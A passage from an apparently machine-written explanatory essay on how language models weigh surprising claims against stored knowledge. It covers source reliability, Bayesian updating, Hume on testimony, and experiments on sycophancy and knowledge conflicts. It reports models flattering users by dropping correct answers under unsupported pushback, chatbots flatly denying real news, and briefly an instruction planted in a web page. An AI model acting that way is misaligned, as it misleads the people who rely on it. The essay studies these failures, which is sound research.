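# Whether language models can tell surprising information they should accept from surprising information they should resist

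## What the question asks

A large language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. It can then answer many factual questions without outside help. But training stops at some date, and people keep using the model for months or years afterwards. During that time the model also reads users' messages, documents, search results and the output of software tools, and some of this material contradicts what it learned. The contradiction may be news or a correction of an error in the training text, but it may also be a mistake, a fabrication or a user's repeated insistence. Researchers want to know whether models can tell these cases apart, and in particular whether they do it by tracking how trustworthy the source is.

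Two cases show why this is hard. On 3 January 2026 American forces seized the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, in Caracas. Some hours later the magazine WIRED asked several chatbots why the United States had invaded Venezuela and captured him. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) reproduces ChatGPT's answer, which began "That didn't happen." According to Marcus, in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news*, the rest of the answer attributed the confusion to sensational headlines and "social media misinformation". In Poland, Rzeczpospolita's *ChatGPT zaprzeczał inwazji na Wenezuelę. Sztuczna inteligencja w chaosie* (2026) reported that the training data for ChatGPT 5.1 ended on 30 September 2024, about fifteen months before the raid. Levante-EMV's *La IA falla con Venezuela* (2026) found forum posts by people who had offered their chatbots screenshots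 of the coverage as proof, only for the chatbots to dismiss them as fakes.

The other case comes from an experiment in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026). The researchers gave models multiple-choice exam questions and kept the ones that a model answered correctly. They followed up with "Are you sure?" and a sentence such as "I believe the answer is C", where C was wrong. The user in these messages gives no reason and claims no expertise. Models often dropped their correct answers, some far more readily than others.

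A developer who knew only the Venezuelan case might train the model to trust what it reads over what it remembers. That would fix the denial but make the exam case worse, because the user's "I believe the answer is C" is also something the model reads. Training the model to favor its memory would protect the exam answers but produce more denials of real news. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026), which argues for a prior instead of a fixed rule about whether memory or text wins, shows how much the kind of fact matters. With models from the Qwen family, its method beat a plain reader by 76 to 96 percentage points when the text contained a wrong fact, but the paper advises care with facts that change over time. A model's memory is a decent check on a document that moves a medieval battle by a century, but a poor one when the document names the current president.

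### The terms

*Stored knowledge* is what a model can answer from its trained weights alone. Most research papers call this "parametric knowledge" or "parametric memory". *Context* is everything the model reads at the time of use, including user messages, documents, search results, and tool outputs. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (2026) makes the same distinction between stored knowledge and context. A *knowledge conflict* occurs when the context contradicts stored knowledge or itself. A simple example from *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) is a factual question that follows the sentence "The capital of France is London."

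Conflict can also exist before the model receives any context. Augenstein (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, distinguishes conflict between context and memory from "intra-memory conflict", in which contradictory versions of a fact in the training text leave the model's knowledge of that fact unstable.

A *source* is whoever or whatever a statement comes from, such as the user, a textbook, a web page or a lookup tool. The model seldom has direct access to the source. When a user types "a university professor says the answer is B", the model has only the user's word that the professor exists. So a statement can have two sources whose reliability matters, here the professor and the user, and the model can estimate the reliability of either only from text.

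People use "belief" in several senses when they describe a model, and a model may believe a claim in one sense but not another. In one sense, a model's belief is the answer it states, which is the easiest thing to record but can mislead. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) compared how often models push back on a false claim when asked to verify it and when a similar claim appears in an ordinary request for information. Pushback was weaker in the ordinary requests, and when the models did correct the user, they obscured the correction with phrases of agreement. A reply that goes along with a false claim is therefore poor evidence that the model would fail to call the claim false if asked.

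"Belief" may also mean a probability. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one), so an experimenter can read off the probability of each option. Suppose a user's remark raises the probability of a wrong option from 5% to 40%, and the right option keeps the other 60%. The stated answer stays the same, but the log-odds of the wrong option, ln(p/(1−p)), rise from about −2.9 to −0.4, which is a large shift. Shapira and colleagues therefore recorded both the share of answers that flipped and the change in log-odds in their experiments on open-weight models.

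Accepting information may also mean acting on it. An agent that replies "noted" to a warning about a faulty file and then loads the file anyway has accepted the warning only in words, when what matters to its user is whether it acts on the warning.

### Improbable and informative

The word "surprising" covers two different quantities. One is improbability, measured by *surprisal*. The surprisal of an observation is the negative logarithm of its probability given what came before, expressed in bits when the logarithm is base 2. Psycholinguists use it to predict reading times (reviewed in *Salience and Attention in Surprisal-Based Accounts of Language Processing*, Zarcone, van Schijndel and colleagues, 2016). A particular mixed sequence of ten fair coin tosses, such as HTTHTHHHTH, has probability 1/1024, so its surprisal is −log₂(1/1024) = 10 bits. Calculating surprisal for a language model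 takes little extra computation because the model already produces the necessary probabilities.

The other quantity is how much the observation teaches. Itti and Baldi (2009), in *Bayesian Surprise Attracts Human Attention*, define *Bayesian surprise* by comparing an observer's beliefs before and after. The observer starts with a probability P(M) for each hypothesis M about the world, sees data D, and arrives by Bayes' theorem at new probabilities P(M|D). The surprise is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions:

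$$S(D) = \sum_M P(M \mid D)\,\log_2 \frac{P(M \mid D)}{P(M)}$$

If the beliefs stay where they were, the surprise is zero, however rare the data.

The coin shows how far the two quantities can diverge. Suppose the observer initially assigns a 1% chance to the coin having two heads. The mixed sequence has a surprisal of about 10 bits, but its Bayesian surprise is only about 0.01 bits because it rules out a possibility the observer already thought unlikely. Ten heads in a row is more probable for this observer, with a surprisal of about 6.5 bits, because a two-headed coin would produce it every time. Yet it raises the probability that the coin has two heads from 1% to 91%, so its Bayesian surprise is about 5.6 bits.

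Itti and Baldi illustrate the difference with television static. When static first fills the screen, it scores high on both measures because nobody could have predicted the pixels and the viewer learns that something has broken. After a few seconds, only the surprisal is still high. The pixels in each new frame are as unpredictable as before, but the viewer has already concluded that there is a fault, and another frame doesn't change that belief.

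In an earlier paper with the same title, Itti and Baldi warned on this basis against treating outliers as informative, because data that are very improbable under each of two rival hypotheses give almost no help in choosing between them. They also claimed that theirs is the only consistent definition of surprise under minimal assumptions. *Novelty or Surprise?* questions whether it is the only Bayesian account or the best one, and calls the example with two hypotheses "very hypothetical". That dispute is about what should be called surprise and doesn't affect the arithmetic of the coin.

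"The capital of France is London" is a highly improbable sentence, but its improbability does not determine how much it should change a reader's beliefs. That depends on how much more often the source would produce the sentence if it were true than if it were false, which statisticians call the likelihood ratio. A source that typed city names at random would produce it equally often in both cases, so the sentence would be no evidence either way. A model that rejected everything it found improbable would be right about the sentence about London and wrong about the news from Caracas, because surprisal alone does not distinguish the two.

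### Two errors

A model can go wrong by moving when it should stay, and by staying when it should move.

| | The model changes its answer | The model keeps its answer |
|---|---|---|
| **The evidence warrants a change** | Warranted update | Stubbornness |
| **The evidence does not warrant a change** | Gullibility | Warranted resistance |

The table shows only whether a model changes its answer. Both errors are matters of degree when measured in probabilities, and a model can adjust a probability in the right direction but by too much.

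The same model can be too easily persuaded about some facts and too resistant to updating others. Augenstein describes tests on a set of questions that separates facts that never change from facts that change over time or depend on the viewpoint. Manipulated text persuaded the models most easily about facts that never change, and the models were less likely to update facts that change regularly, which is the reverse of what one would hope for. The underlying work dates from 2024, so it is weak evidence of how current systems score, but it does rule out the idea that models vary only along a single scale from gullible to stubborn and need just a small adjustment. Augenstein also notes that the prior question of when context *should* override stored knowledge remains underexplored.

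Newer models show a related problem. Shapira and colleagues measured how often a model adopts an answer (its adoption rate) when the user asserts it and when the prompt credits it to a trustworthy source, such as a textbook or an expert. Claude Sonnet 5 adopted the user's answer in 78% of cases and the credible source's in 98%. Claude Opus 5's rates were 21% and 27%. On half of the questions, the model had started out wrong and the asserted answer was right, so Opus 5's low rates include corrections that it rejected. An evaluation of deference to users alone would rank Opus 5 far ahead. But its two rates differ by 6 percentage points, compared with 20 for Sonnet 5, so it distinguished less between the weak source and the strong one. The ability to distinguish between them is called *discrimination*, and it is separate from a general readiness or reluctance to change one's answer.

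Many test sets cannot measure whether a model can tell surprising information it should accept from surprising information it should resist. The data-building instructions in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, for example, specify passages that always argue for a wrong answer. That is a sensible way to study deference to false documents, but a model that ignored every document would look perfect.

### Warrant and outcome

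Whether an update is warranted depends on the evidence available at the time. Shapira and colleagues rightly argue against scoring an update by whether the new answer is true. A model does not have the answer key. If a standard textbook contains a misprint and the model adopts it, the update is warranted even though the answer is wrong. If a user says "I believe it's C" with no reason, and the model abandons a well-supported B for a C that proves correct, the update is unwarranted and the model is right only by luck. Scoring by accuracy alone would penalize the first update and reward the second.

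Under this standard, a model without search results had some reason to doubt the Venezuelan invasion, because a question that presupposes an invasion is not strong evidence of one. But training data that stop in 2024 contain almost nothing about a particular morning in 2026, so they did not support a flat denial. "I have no information about this" would have been a defensible answer to WIRED's question, even though the raid was real. Google's Gemini 3 also lacked grounds for denial when it refused for a while to accept the date, as reported in Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025*.

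The exam case is simpler and is an example of *factual sycophancy*, which means endorsing a claim the model would otherwise reject because the user appears to believe it. Shapira and colleagues restrict the term to false claims. But a model makes the same mistake when it gives way to an unsupported claim that happens to be true, because the user's assertion is no better as evidence. The definition covers a model that gives way to seek approval as well as one that treats the user's opinion as stronger evidence than it is.

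### Believing and obeying

A message can contain statements, which a model can believe, and instructions, which it can follow. A source may deserve one response without the other. If a user asks for a short story set in an alternative Europe where London is the capital of France, the model should write it without changing its beliefs about the real France. A railway's website is a good authority on departure times, but if the page contains a buried instruction to forward the user's emails, the site's reliability about trains is no reason to comply.

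Accepting surprising information and resisting it can look identical in a model's output. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* reports that Gemini 3, when asked to edit part of its author's newsletter about recent events in AI, made the edits while the summary of its reasoning called the material a "purely fictional scenario". Anyone who saw only the edited text would have assumed that the model accepted the events as real.

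Experiments can also blur the line between accepting information and following an instruction. In one of the follow-up messages that Shapira and colleagues used, the user says they have reasoned their way to an answer and ends with "Please update your answer." A model that switches may have given the user's reasoning too much weight, or it may have followed the instruction to update.

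## How far a surprising report should move an ideal reasoner

An ideal reasoner weighs a surprising report by Bayes's theorem, which is easiest to apply in the form of odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a claim with a probability of 2% has odds of 2 to 98, or 1 to 49. Let H be the claim and E the event that a source reports it. Then

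$$\frac{P(H\mid E)}{P(\neg H\mid E)}=\frac{P(E\mid H)\,P(H)/P(E)}{P(E\mid \neg H)\,P(\neg H)/P(E)}=\frac{P(E\mid H)}{P(E\mid \neg H)}\times\frac{P(H)}{P(\neg H)}$$

P(E) cancels, which leaves the posterior odds equal to the likelihood ratio times the prior odds. The prior odds account for everything the reasoner knew beforehand, so the report changes the odds only through the likelihood ratio.

Take a source that answers yes-or-no questions and is equally accurate whether the true answer is yes or no. With 95% accuracy it says yes to 95% of true claims and 5% of false ones, so its likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.05 = 19. For a claim with a prior of 2%, a yes should have these effects:

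| Accuracy of the source | Likelihood ratio | Belief after a yes |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 1.2 | 2.4% |
| 95% | 19 | 28% |
| 99.9% | 999 | 95% |

Counting cases shows why the figure is only 28%. Out of 1,000 claims of this kind, 20 are true and 980 are false. The 95% source affirms 19 of the true ones and 49 of the false ones, so only 19 of the 68 claims it affirms are true. Even a source this accurate is wrong most of the time when it affirms something this unlikely. A reasoner who has to give one answer should therefore keep the old one, even though its belief in the new one should have risen fourteenfold.

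On a logarithmic scale, the rule becomes addition. A yes from the 95% source adds ln 19, about 2.9, to a claim's log-odds, whatever its prior. So an experimenter can check whether a reasoner moved by the right amount for a given source without first agreeing on how plausible the claim was.

### When the report changes trust in the source

Treating a source's accuracy as fixed is a simplification, because what a source says is also evidence of how accurate it is. Someone who hears a stranger assert that the Earth is flat has reason to trust the stranger less. *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) describes two models that update belief in the claim and trust in the source together. In the simpler one, due to the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, a source is either reliable and reports the truth,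 or unreliable and gives answers that have no connection with the truth.

Let p be the prior probability of the claim, r the probability that the source is reliable, and a the probability that an unreliable source says yes. A reliable source says yes only if the claim is true. An unreliable one says yes with probability a either way. The likelihood ratio of a yes is therefore

$$\frac{r+(1-r)a}{(1-r)a}$$

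and the probability that the source is reliable, once it has said yes, is

$$P(\text{reliable}\mid\text{yes})=\frac{rp}{rp+(1-r)a}$$

With p = 0.02 and r = 0.8, everything depends on a:

| a | Likelihood ratio | Belief in the claim | Trust in the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 9% | 7% |
| 0.5 | 9 | 16% | 14% |
| 0.02 | 201 | 80% | 80% |
| 0.001 | 4,001 | 99% | 99% |

When a is 0.5, an unreliable source says yes half the time, while a reliable one says yes to claims like this only 2% of the time. An unreliable source is therefore 25 times as likely to say yes, and trust in the source falls from 80% to 14% after a yes. When a is 0.02, both kinds of source say yes equally often, so a yes is not evidence of which kind this is. Trust stays at 80%, and belief in the claim rises to about the same level.

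A raffle with fifty tickets shows where the two values of a might come from. Each ticket has a 2% chance of winning. If someone asks "Did ticket 37 win?", a careless person may say yes without checking, so a is about 0.5. If the question is "Which ticket won?", a careless person would say "37" only one time in fifty, so a is 0.02. The claim is equally improbable in both cases, but an ideal reasoner should give it 80% belief when the source volunteers the number and 16% when the source only says yes. A careless source would rarely volunteer "37", so that answer is evidence that the source knows which ticket won.

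This changes if the person holds ticket 37 and, when unreliable, would always claim that it won. Then a is 1, and belief should rise to only 9%. Similarly, few people would name a particular obscure village by accident, but people who invent news tend to invent dramatic stories, so a can be high for a dramatic claim even when it is very specific.

Under the formula, a yes lowers trust in the source if a is greater than p and raises it if a is less than p. An improbable claim therefore lowers trust only if an unreliable source would make it more often than such a claim would be true. Collins and colleagues write that a claim with a prior below 50% lowers trust in whoever makes it, which is the special case where an unreliable source flips a coin.

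The other model, from Erik Olsson and Staffan Angere, replaces the two kinds of source with a range that runs from always right, through random, to always wrong. A source near the always-wrong end is "anti-reliable", and its reports are evidence for the opposite of what it says. If a used-car dealer is right about his cars only a quarter of the time, his assertion of a claim about one has a likelihood ratio of one third and should lower a 2% belief in that claim to about 0.7%.

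### Hume on miracles

In his *Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748), David Hume considered the extreme case and argued that testimony can establish a miracle only if the falsehood of the testimony would be more miraculous than the event. On one reading, this is Bayes's theorem, which applies equally to any other surprising report. The reasoner compares the probability that the event happened and the witness reported it with the probability that it didn't happen and the witness reported it anyway. For the 2% claim and the 95% source, these are 0.019 and 0.049, so the testimony isn't enough to establish the claim. For the 99.9% source, they are about 0.020 and 0.001, so the testimony is enough.

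Hume seems to have wanted a stronger conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his central claim that, because experience has established the laws of nature, the proof against a miracle is "as entire as any argument from experience can possibly be imagined". Philosophers still disagree about how strong he meant this to be. Rockwood, in *Two (Failed) Versions of Hume's Argument Against Miracles*, distinguishes a version in which the rarity of miracles is strong but defeasible evidence from one in which the constancy of nature's laws is decisive, and he thinks both fail. The weaker version assigns miracles very low prior odds, which a large enough likelihood ratio can overcome. The stronger version amounts to prior odds of zero, which no likelihood ratio can raise.

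*Tall Tales and Testimony to the Miraculous* quotes the philosopher John Earman's judgment that Hume's principles, once made explicit, are "vapid, specious, or at variance with actual scientific practice". The same paper finds some sense in J. L. Mackie's suggestion that independent evidence that a type of event is not "on the cards" should weigh heavily against reports of it. Such evidence should lower the event's prior probability, which is consistent with Bayes's theorem. But no amount of past regularity justifies a prior of zero for an event that testimony could in principle establish. ChatGPT's flat denial of the raid on Caracas resembled the stronger version of Hume's argument, under which no report, however good, could change a reasoner's mind.

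Hume's setting also differs from a language model's because his reader weighs personal experience of nature against someone else's word. Wu (2026), in *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes*, points out that a model which learns about external events only from a text corpus and written reports has no firsthand evidence of them. Its stored knowledge is also testimony, much of it from unnamed sources of mixed quality. When a document contradicts that knowledge, the model has to weigh new testimony against old, and the old testimony doesn't automatically deserve the authority that Hume gave to experience.

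### More than one witness

If several witnesses report independently, their likelihood ratios multiply. Two sources with 95% accuracy that both affirm the 2% claim have a combined ratio of 19 × 19 = 361, which raises belief to 88%. A third raises it above 99%. Twenty independent sources with only 55% accuracy, if they all agreed, would raise belief in the claim from 2% to just past 50%.

Witnesses are independent here if, once the truth of the claim is fixed, one witness's report doesn't affect the probability of another's. Ten websites that copy one news agency are not independent. If the second source only repeats the first, its report adds nothing and belief stays at 28%. If it copies half the time and checks for itself the other half, the combined ratio is about 35 and belief reaches 42%, much nearer to the value for one witness than to the value for two independent witnesses. A reader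 who suspects copying but can't confirm it should discount the second report heavily.

Corroboration also restores trust in a source. When the earlier source, which is reliable with probability 0.8 and otherwise flips a coin, said yes to the 2% claim, the reasoner's trust in it fell to 14%. If a second, independent source of the same kind also says yes, belief in the claim rises to 62% and trust in the first source recovers to 55%. The earlier drop in trust was still correct given the evidence available at the time.

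Collins and colleagues caution, drawing on formal epistemology, that evidence from independent sources is not always more compelling, and that testimony that fits together is not necessarily more likely to be true. The value of a second report depends on how reliable both sources are and how each got its information.

### Competence and motive

An unreliable source may be careless, but people also mislead each other on purpose. In *Epistemic Vigilance*, Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) claim that humans have a suite of cognitive mechanisms for guarding against misinformation from others, which they call *epistemic vigilance*. These mechanisms guard against both incompetence and dishonesty, and Sperber and colleagues regard dishonesty as the greater problem. Other people are wrong about as often as we are and know things we don't, so relying on their competence would usually benefit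 us even without checks, but other people's interests rarely coincide exactly with ours.

Sperber and colleagues argue that vigilance is the opposite of blind trust but is compatible with trust. Similarly, pedestrians walk confidently through a crowd because they keep a low-level watch on where everyone is going. Some philosophers and psychologists hold instead that people believe what they hear by default and examine it only when circumstances call for it. Sperber and colleagues reply that a person who isn't already watching has no obvious way to recognize those circumstances.

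The psychologist Daniel Gilbert and his colleagues produced well-known evidence that people believe statements by default. Their participants read made-up definitions such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by the word TRUE or FALSE. When participants were distracted during the word FALSE, they tended to remember the sentence as true. Sperber and colleagues reply that the participants had no reason to care what a Monishna was. When Hasson, Simmons and Todorov (2005) ran similar experiments with sentences whose falsehood would matter, such as "Patrick is a good father", automatic acceptance disappeared. The reply weakens Gilbert's general conclusion, but it leaves open how vigilant people are about the many things they care about only somewhat.

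Oktar and colleagues, in *Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice*, turn the part about motives into a formula. Let R_S(x) be what the speaker gains if the listener takes action x, and R_L(x) what the listener gains. The speaker cares about a mixture of the two,

$$R(x)=\lambda R_L(x)+(1-\lambda)R_S(x)$$

where λ runs from 0 for pure selfishness to 1 for pure altruism. The more a recommendation would increase this mixed reward, the likelier the speaker is to make it. The listener then reasons backward from the recommendation to how good the action really is for her. If a selfish stranger earns $1,000 whenever someone signs up for a credit card, he would recommend the card whether or not it was any good. The bonus already explains the recommendation, so the listener needn't suppose that the card is good. In the raffle's terms, the motive raises a.

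They tested this on 626 American adults, who judged recommendations about credit cards, houses and medical treatment. In the credit-card story, the adviser was a stranger, a neighbor, a close friend or a romantic partner and earned a bonus of $0 to $1,000. Larger bonuses made people more skeptical, but less so when the adviser cared about them. The formula's predictions correlated with the average judgments at 0.94 or higher in all three stories, but a cruder rule, benevolence minus incentive, fit the overall data about as well.

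A follow-up with 555 people tested the formula against the crude rule by making the speaker and the listener share the reward, for example by splitting the card's bonus equally. With shared rewards, a larger bonus should increase trust, and it did. The formula's correlations stayed at 0.96, while the crude rule's turned negative. The crude rule could fit this experiment if it added the incentive instead of subtracting it, but no single version fits both experiments. The researchers excluded 83 people who didn't understand that the rewards were linked, so the result describes people who did. Researchers have since asked whether language models are also sensitive to motives.

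### How people weigh claims and sources

Collins and colleagues tested whether trust in a source and belief in its claims affect each other when people know almost nothing about the source. For example, participants read a claim that one of the best remedies for a severe cough is valium, or that it is plenty to drink. The speaker was either a clinical nurse specialist or a drug addict. On a scale from 0 to 10, a reliable speaker made claims 1.8 points more convincing, and an unreliable one made them 0.7 points less convincing. A repetition with a different group found an increase of 2.2 points and a decrease of 1.7. The decrease for unreliable speakers fits Olsson and Angere's model better than Bovens and Hartmann's, in which a worthless source has no effect.

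The influence in the other direction, from the claim to the speaker's perceived reliability, was weaker. Expected claims raised perceived reliability by about half a point in both groups. Unexpected claims lowered it by 1.1 points in the first group but by only 0.2 in the second, too little to distinguish from no change. In a last experiment, which didn't mention reliability, 416 people heard a speaker make an expected claim, an unexpected claim or no claim, and then judged a neutral claim from the same speaker. The neutral claim was 0.6 points more convincing after an expected claim than after an unexpected one, although neither group differed clearly from the people who had heard no first claim.

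These experiments are stronger evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size. People rated convincingness on a ten-point scale, which is not a probability, so the data can't show whether they changed their beliefs as much as they should have. The drug addict who recommends valium may also have a motive for doing so, which makes at least that example harder to interpret.

Schulz, Streicher and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms of mistrust*, came closer to measuring the amount. Their participants lived on an imaginary planet and judged whether a green or a blue policy was better. Each time, five experts from a news station endorsed one color or the other. At a helpful station each expert was right 75% of the time, at a random station 50%, and at an "opposite" station 25%. Anyone who reversed the opposite station's reports would learn as much from them as from the helpful station's.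 Experts at a biased station endorsed blue 90% of the time when blue was better and 50% of the time when green was better.

Because the researchers set these numbers, they could calculate the ideal response. Suppose three of the five experts endorse blue. Blue is then 75% likely to be better if the station is helpful, but only 19% likely if it is biased, because a station biased so strongly toward blue would usually produce more than three endorsements if blue were better.

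In the main version, 123 people were shown the right answer after every round. After 28 rounds with each station they had learned, on average, to follow the helpful station and reverse the opposite station's endorsements, though they still gave the random station a little credit. Three blue endorsements from the biased station left them close to undecided, so they had noticed the slant but not fully corrected for it. They also started out trusting, with an initial estimate of an expert's accuracy of about 60%, according to a model fitted to their choices.

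Another 111 people, who were never told the right answer and saw only the votes of a second panel whose experts were right 75% of the time, did worse. The opposite station at first misled them so badly that they scored below chance, and most never detected the biased station's slant. Schulz and colleagues note that this kind of learning cannot succeed without some outside check. A reasoner with full feedback can keep a tally of when each source was right, but one with no feedback can compare a report only with its own opinion.

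### Where the ideal goes wrong

The joint model makes that comparison, and it can entrench a false belief. Suppose the same source, which is reliable with probability 0.8 and otherwise flips a coin, affirms two unrelated claims. Both are true, but the reasoner gives each a prior of 2%. After the first report, trust in the source is 14% and belief in that claim is 16%. After the second, trust falls to 0.6% and belief in each claim ends up at 2.6%, so the second true report undoes most of the first one's effect. Each step is correct by Bayes's theorem. The error is in the priors, and it persists because the reasoner has learned to ignore the source that could have corrected it.

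Collins and colleagues connect this with political polarization. Their participants did not know the unexpected claims to be false and gave them middling ratings beforehand, about 3 and 4.3 out of 10. If a claim only has to be unexpected to lower trust in the speaker, opponents will constantly discount each other without ever catching each other in an error. The problem is worse if they treat each other as anti-reliable, because a true statement from the other side then pushes belief away from the truth. Simulated societies of agents who update by Olsson and Angere's model typically split into opposed camps.

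A reasoner whose knowledge stops at a certain date is especially at risk of distrusting a good source. A newspaper from two years later will contain dozens of statements that look improbable to it, and if it counts each one against the newspaper, it will end up trusting its most informative source the least. The remedy within the theory is to hold vague priors about matters that may have changed, give weight to details a careless source would be unlikely to come up with, and look for independent confirmation before dismissing the source.

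Even without entrenchment, the calculation needs numbers that a reasoner rarely has. After a yes from the 95% source, belief should be 4% if the prior was 0.2% and 68% if the prior was 10%. If the source's accuracy is 99% instead of 95%, belief in the original 2% claim should rise to 67% instead of 28%. Two careful people could easily differ by that much about a prior or an accuracy. The theorem does not supply these inputs. As Wu emphasizes, it relates probabilities over a set of hypotheses that someone has already specified, and it leaves open where that set came from. The ideal is therefore more useful for ranking responses than for choosing a particular one. Whatever the exact figures, a report from a more accurate source should move belief further, and a copied report should move it less than an independent one.

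A prompt adds another unknown, because the label on a source is itself only a claim. Collins and colleagues distinguish how much a source's endorsement is worth from how faithfully someone passes evidence along. Both matter when a user types "a university professor says the answer is B". Suppose the professor is right 95% of the time, but there is a 10% chance that the user invented the attribution and would have attached it to B regardless. The likelihood ratio drops from 19 to (0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1)/(0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1), or about 6.6, and belief in a claim that started at 2% rises to 12% instead of 28%. Even if the professor were replaced with an infallible oracle, the ratio would be only 1/0.1 = 10, and belief would rise to 17%.

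The user's honesty therefore limits how much any title can add. This makes it harder to interpret the small gap that Shapira and colleagues found for Claude Opus 5 between answers asserted by the user and answers credited to a textbook or an expert. A reasoner who doubted those credits would show a smaller gap than an experimenter who trusted them would expect.

### Why surprise can't stand in for reliability

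Surprisal is no use for deciding when to learn, because television static still has high surprisal after the viewer has stopped learning anything from it.

Bayesian surprise measures how far beliefs move, so it looks more promising, but it doesn't show whether they should have moved. If a reader correctly treats a source as 95% accurate, a yes to the 2% claim has a Bayesian surprise of about 0.7 bits. If the reader mistakes it for a 99.9% accurate source, the figure is 5.1 bits. The increase comes from the reader's mistake, since the evidence is the same in both cases.

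Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Mutual Information Surprise*, raise a different objection, that Bayesian surprise grows "stubborn" as data accumulate. Their example is the J particle, which lived unusually long for its class. One exception would hardly have changed the estimates of physicists who already had a large body of data on particle lifetimes. But the stubbornness comes partly from the choice of hypotheses, which weakens the example. Physicists who had allowed beforehand for a new kind of particle could have become much more confident that they had found one.

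Their alternative looks at many observations together. Mutual information, I(x; y) = H(y) − H(y | x), measures how much knowing an input x reduces uncertainty about an output y. If Î_n is its estimated value after n observations, the mutual information surprise of m further observations is

$$\text{MIS}=\hat I_{n+m}-\hat I_n$$

A change above the expected range suggests that the observer's understanding of the relationship has suddenly improved, and a change below it suggests stagnation or noise. In one test, the output was the last digit of the input. After 100 observations of inputs up to 30, the researchers sampled new inputs up to 100. The measure stayed within its expected range when the outputs were correct and fell below it when the researchers replaced them with random digits. Surprisal and Bayesian surprise for single observations varied erratically in both cases. Some of that variation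 may come from the prediction model behind those two measures, which assumes smooth relationships and so is poorly suited to last digits.

Their procedure never reacts to a single observation because, they argue, one point could be informative or erroneous, and only further observations can show which. The same is true of a surprising statement. Mutual information can also measure how informative a source is, with the truth as x and the source's answer as y. When yes and no are equally likely to be the true answer, a source that is right 95% of the time provides about 0.71 bits per answer, and one that is right 55% of the time provides about 0.007. But estimating either figure requires a record of the source's past answers and a way to check which were true.

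## Experiments that vary the support stated for a claim

Building such a record takes many questions, so most experiments on language models state the support for a claim in the prompt instead. The same false statement can follow "I've heard that", "According to the World Factbook" or "A source that is correct 90% of the time". If nothing else in the prompt changes, a difference in the model's answers shows that the stated support had an effect. To judge the size of that effect, we first need to know how models respond to a claim with no stated support.

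### A claim with no stated source

Current models nearly always accept a false claim stated without a source. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, asked five models 450 factual questions, each preceded by an unsourced sentence that gave a wrong answer. For example, a question about who directed a film followed a sentence naming the wrong director. Claude Sonnet 4.6 adopted the wrong answer in 99.1% of cases, GPT-5.5 in 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 97.6%.

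Earlier experiments had produced conflicting figures. In 2021, Longpre and colleagues replaced the right answer in passages with a wrong one, and their models still gave the answer they had learned in training about 47% of the time. In 2024, Xie and colleagues used fluent passages that supported wrong answers, and models adopted those answers about 96% of the time. Jeripity Venkata attributes the gap to coherence, because when only a name changes, the rest of the passage still fits the original name and a model can detect the mismatch.

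A larger replication gives this some support. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, gave 31 open-weight models false statements such as "The capital of Poland is London". Replacing the single sentence with a coherent passage of about 120 tokens made every model more likely to give the false answer, by a median of 19 percentage points. But coherence can't be the whole explanation, because models almost always adopted the sentences in Jeripity Venkata's experiment, which had no surrounding passage. Models had also changed a great deal since 2021.

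The rates are also high because a sentence followed by a question looks like a reading test. In a separate experiment, Jeripity Venkata kept the false sentence and changed the instruction. Adoption stayed near 100% when the prompt told the model to answer only from the document, but fell to between 6% and 71%, depending on the model, when the prompt told it to use its own knowledge. Much of the baseline therefore reflects how the model interprets its task, and only part reflects whether it accepts the claim.

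Adoption also fell when the model had already answered. In this version, the user replied to the model's earlier answer with "New source disagrees" and the false sentence. Claude's rate dropped to 85.1% and GPT-5.5's to 84.0%. Models kept their answers more often for well-known facts than for obscure ones. Llama 4 Maverick gave up its answer in 84.6% of cases for the third of subjects with the fewest Wikipedia views and in 53.8% for the third with the most. A reasoner with a stronger prior for familiar facts should show this pattern. However, each model had 444 conversations, which implies that the test included facts the model had got wrong at the start. The model may not have known some of the obscure facts in the first place.

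Details irrelevant to whether the claim is true can matter even more. Fouilhé and colleagues kept the false statement about a capital and changed only how the prompt asked for the answer. Replacing "Q: What is the capital of" with "Of course, the capital of" caused a 95-point change in how often Qwen3-14B gave the capital it had learned (the paper's abstract gives the largest such change as 80). In another test, they inserted a paragraph about plant cells between the statement and the question. This raised the share of false answers from 29% to 93% for Pythia-2.8B, an older model, but lowered it in some Qwen3 and Ministral models, by up to 28 and 39 points respectively. An adoption rate can therefore show the effect of stated support only when compared with the rate for a prompt that differs only in that support.

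### How users word a claim

*It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* makes this comparison for 19 ways of expressing a belief, using 3,462 false statements, each worded in all 19 ways. The wordings include an appeal to authority ("According to the World Factbook, the capital of France is London"), a report of someone's belief ("My brother believes"), hearsay ("I've heard that"), certainty ("definitely") and doubt ("might be"). The researchers tested each model only on facts it got right without the added sentence. A model counted as accepting the claim only if it then answered no to "Is Paris the capital of France?" and yes to the same question about London, so a model that always answered yes, or always no, would not count.

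Across 16 models with up to 30 billion parameters, appeals to authority were among the more persuasive wordings, while expressions of doubt and reports of someone's belief were among the less persuasive. A reasoner that tracked reliability would show the same pattern. But a formal tone, an emotional appeal and the tone people use with small children were also more persuasive than average, though none of these is evidence for the claim. Hearsay and the word "definitely" were not notably more or less persuasive than average.

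Other results on the list are hard to interpret as belief. "Suppose London is the capital of France" ranked as persuasive, but a model that then agrees London is the capital may only be supposing it, as the user asked. "Remember that London is the capital of France" is an instruction too. A counterfactual such as "If Berlin weren't the capital of Germany, London would be the capital of France" doesn't assert that London is the capital, so models were right to give it little weight.

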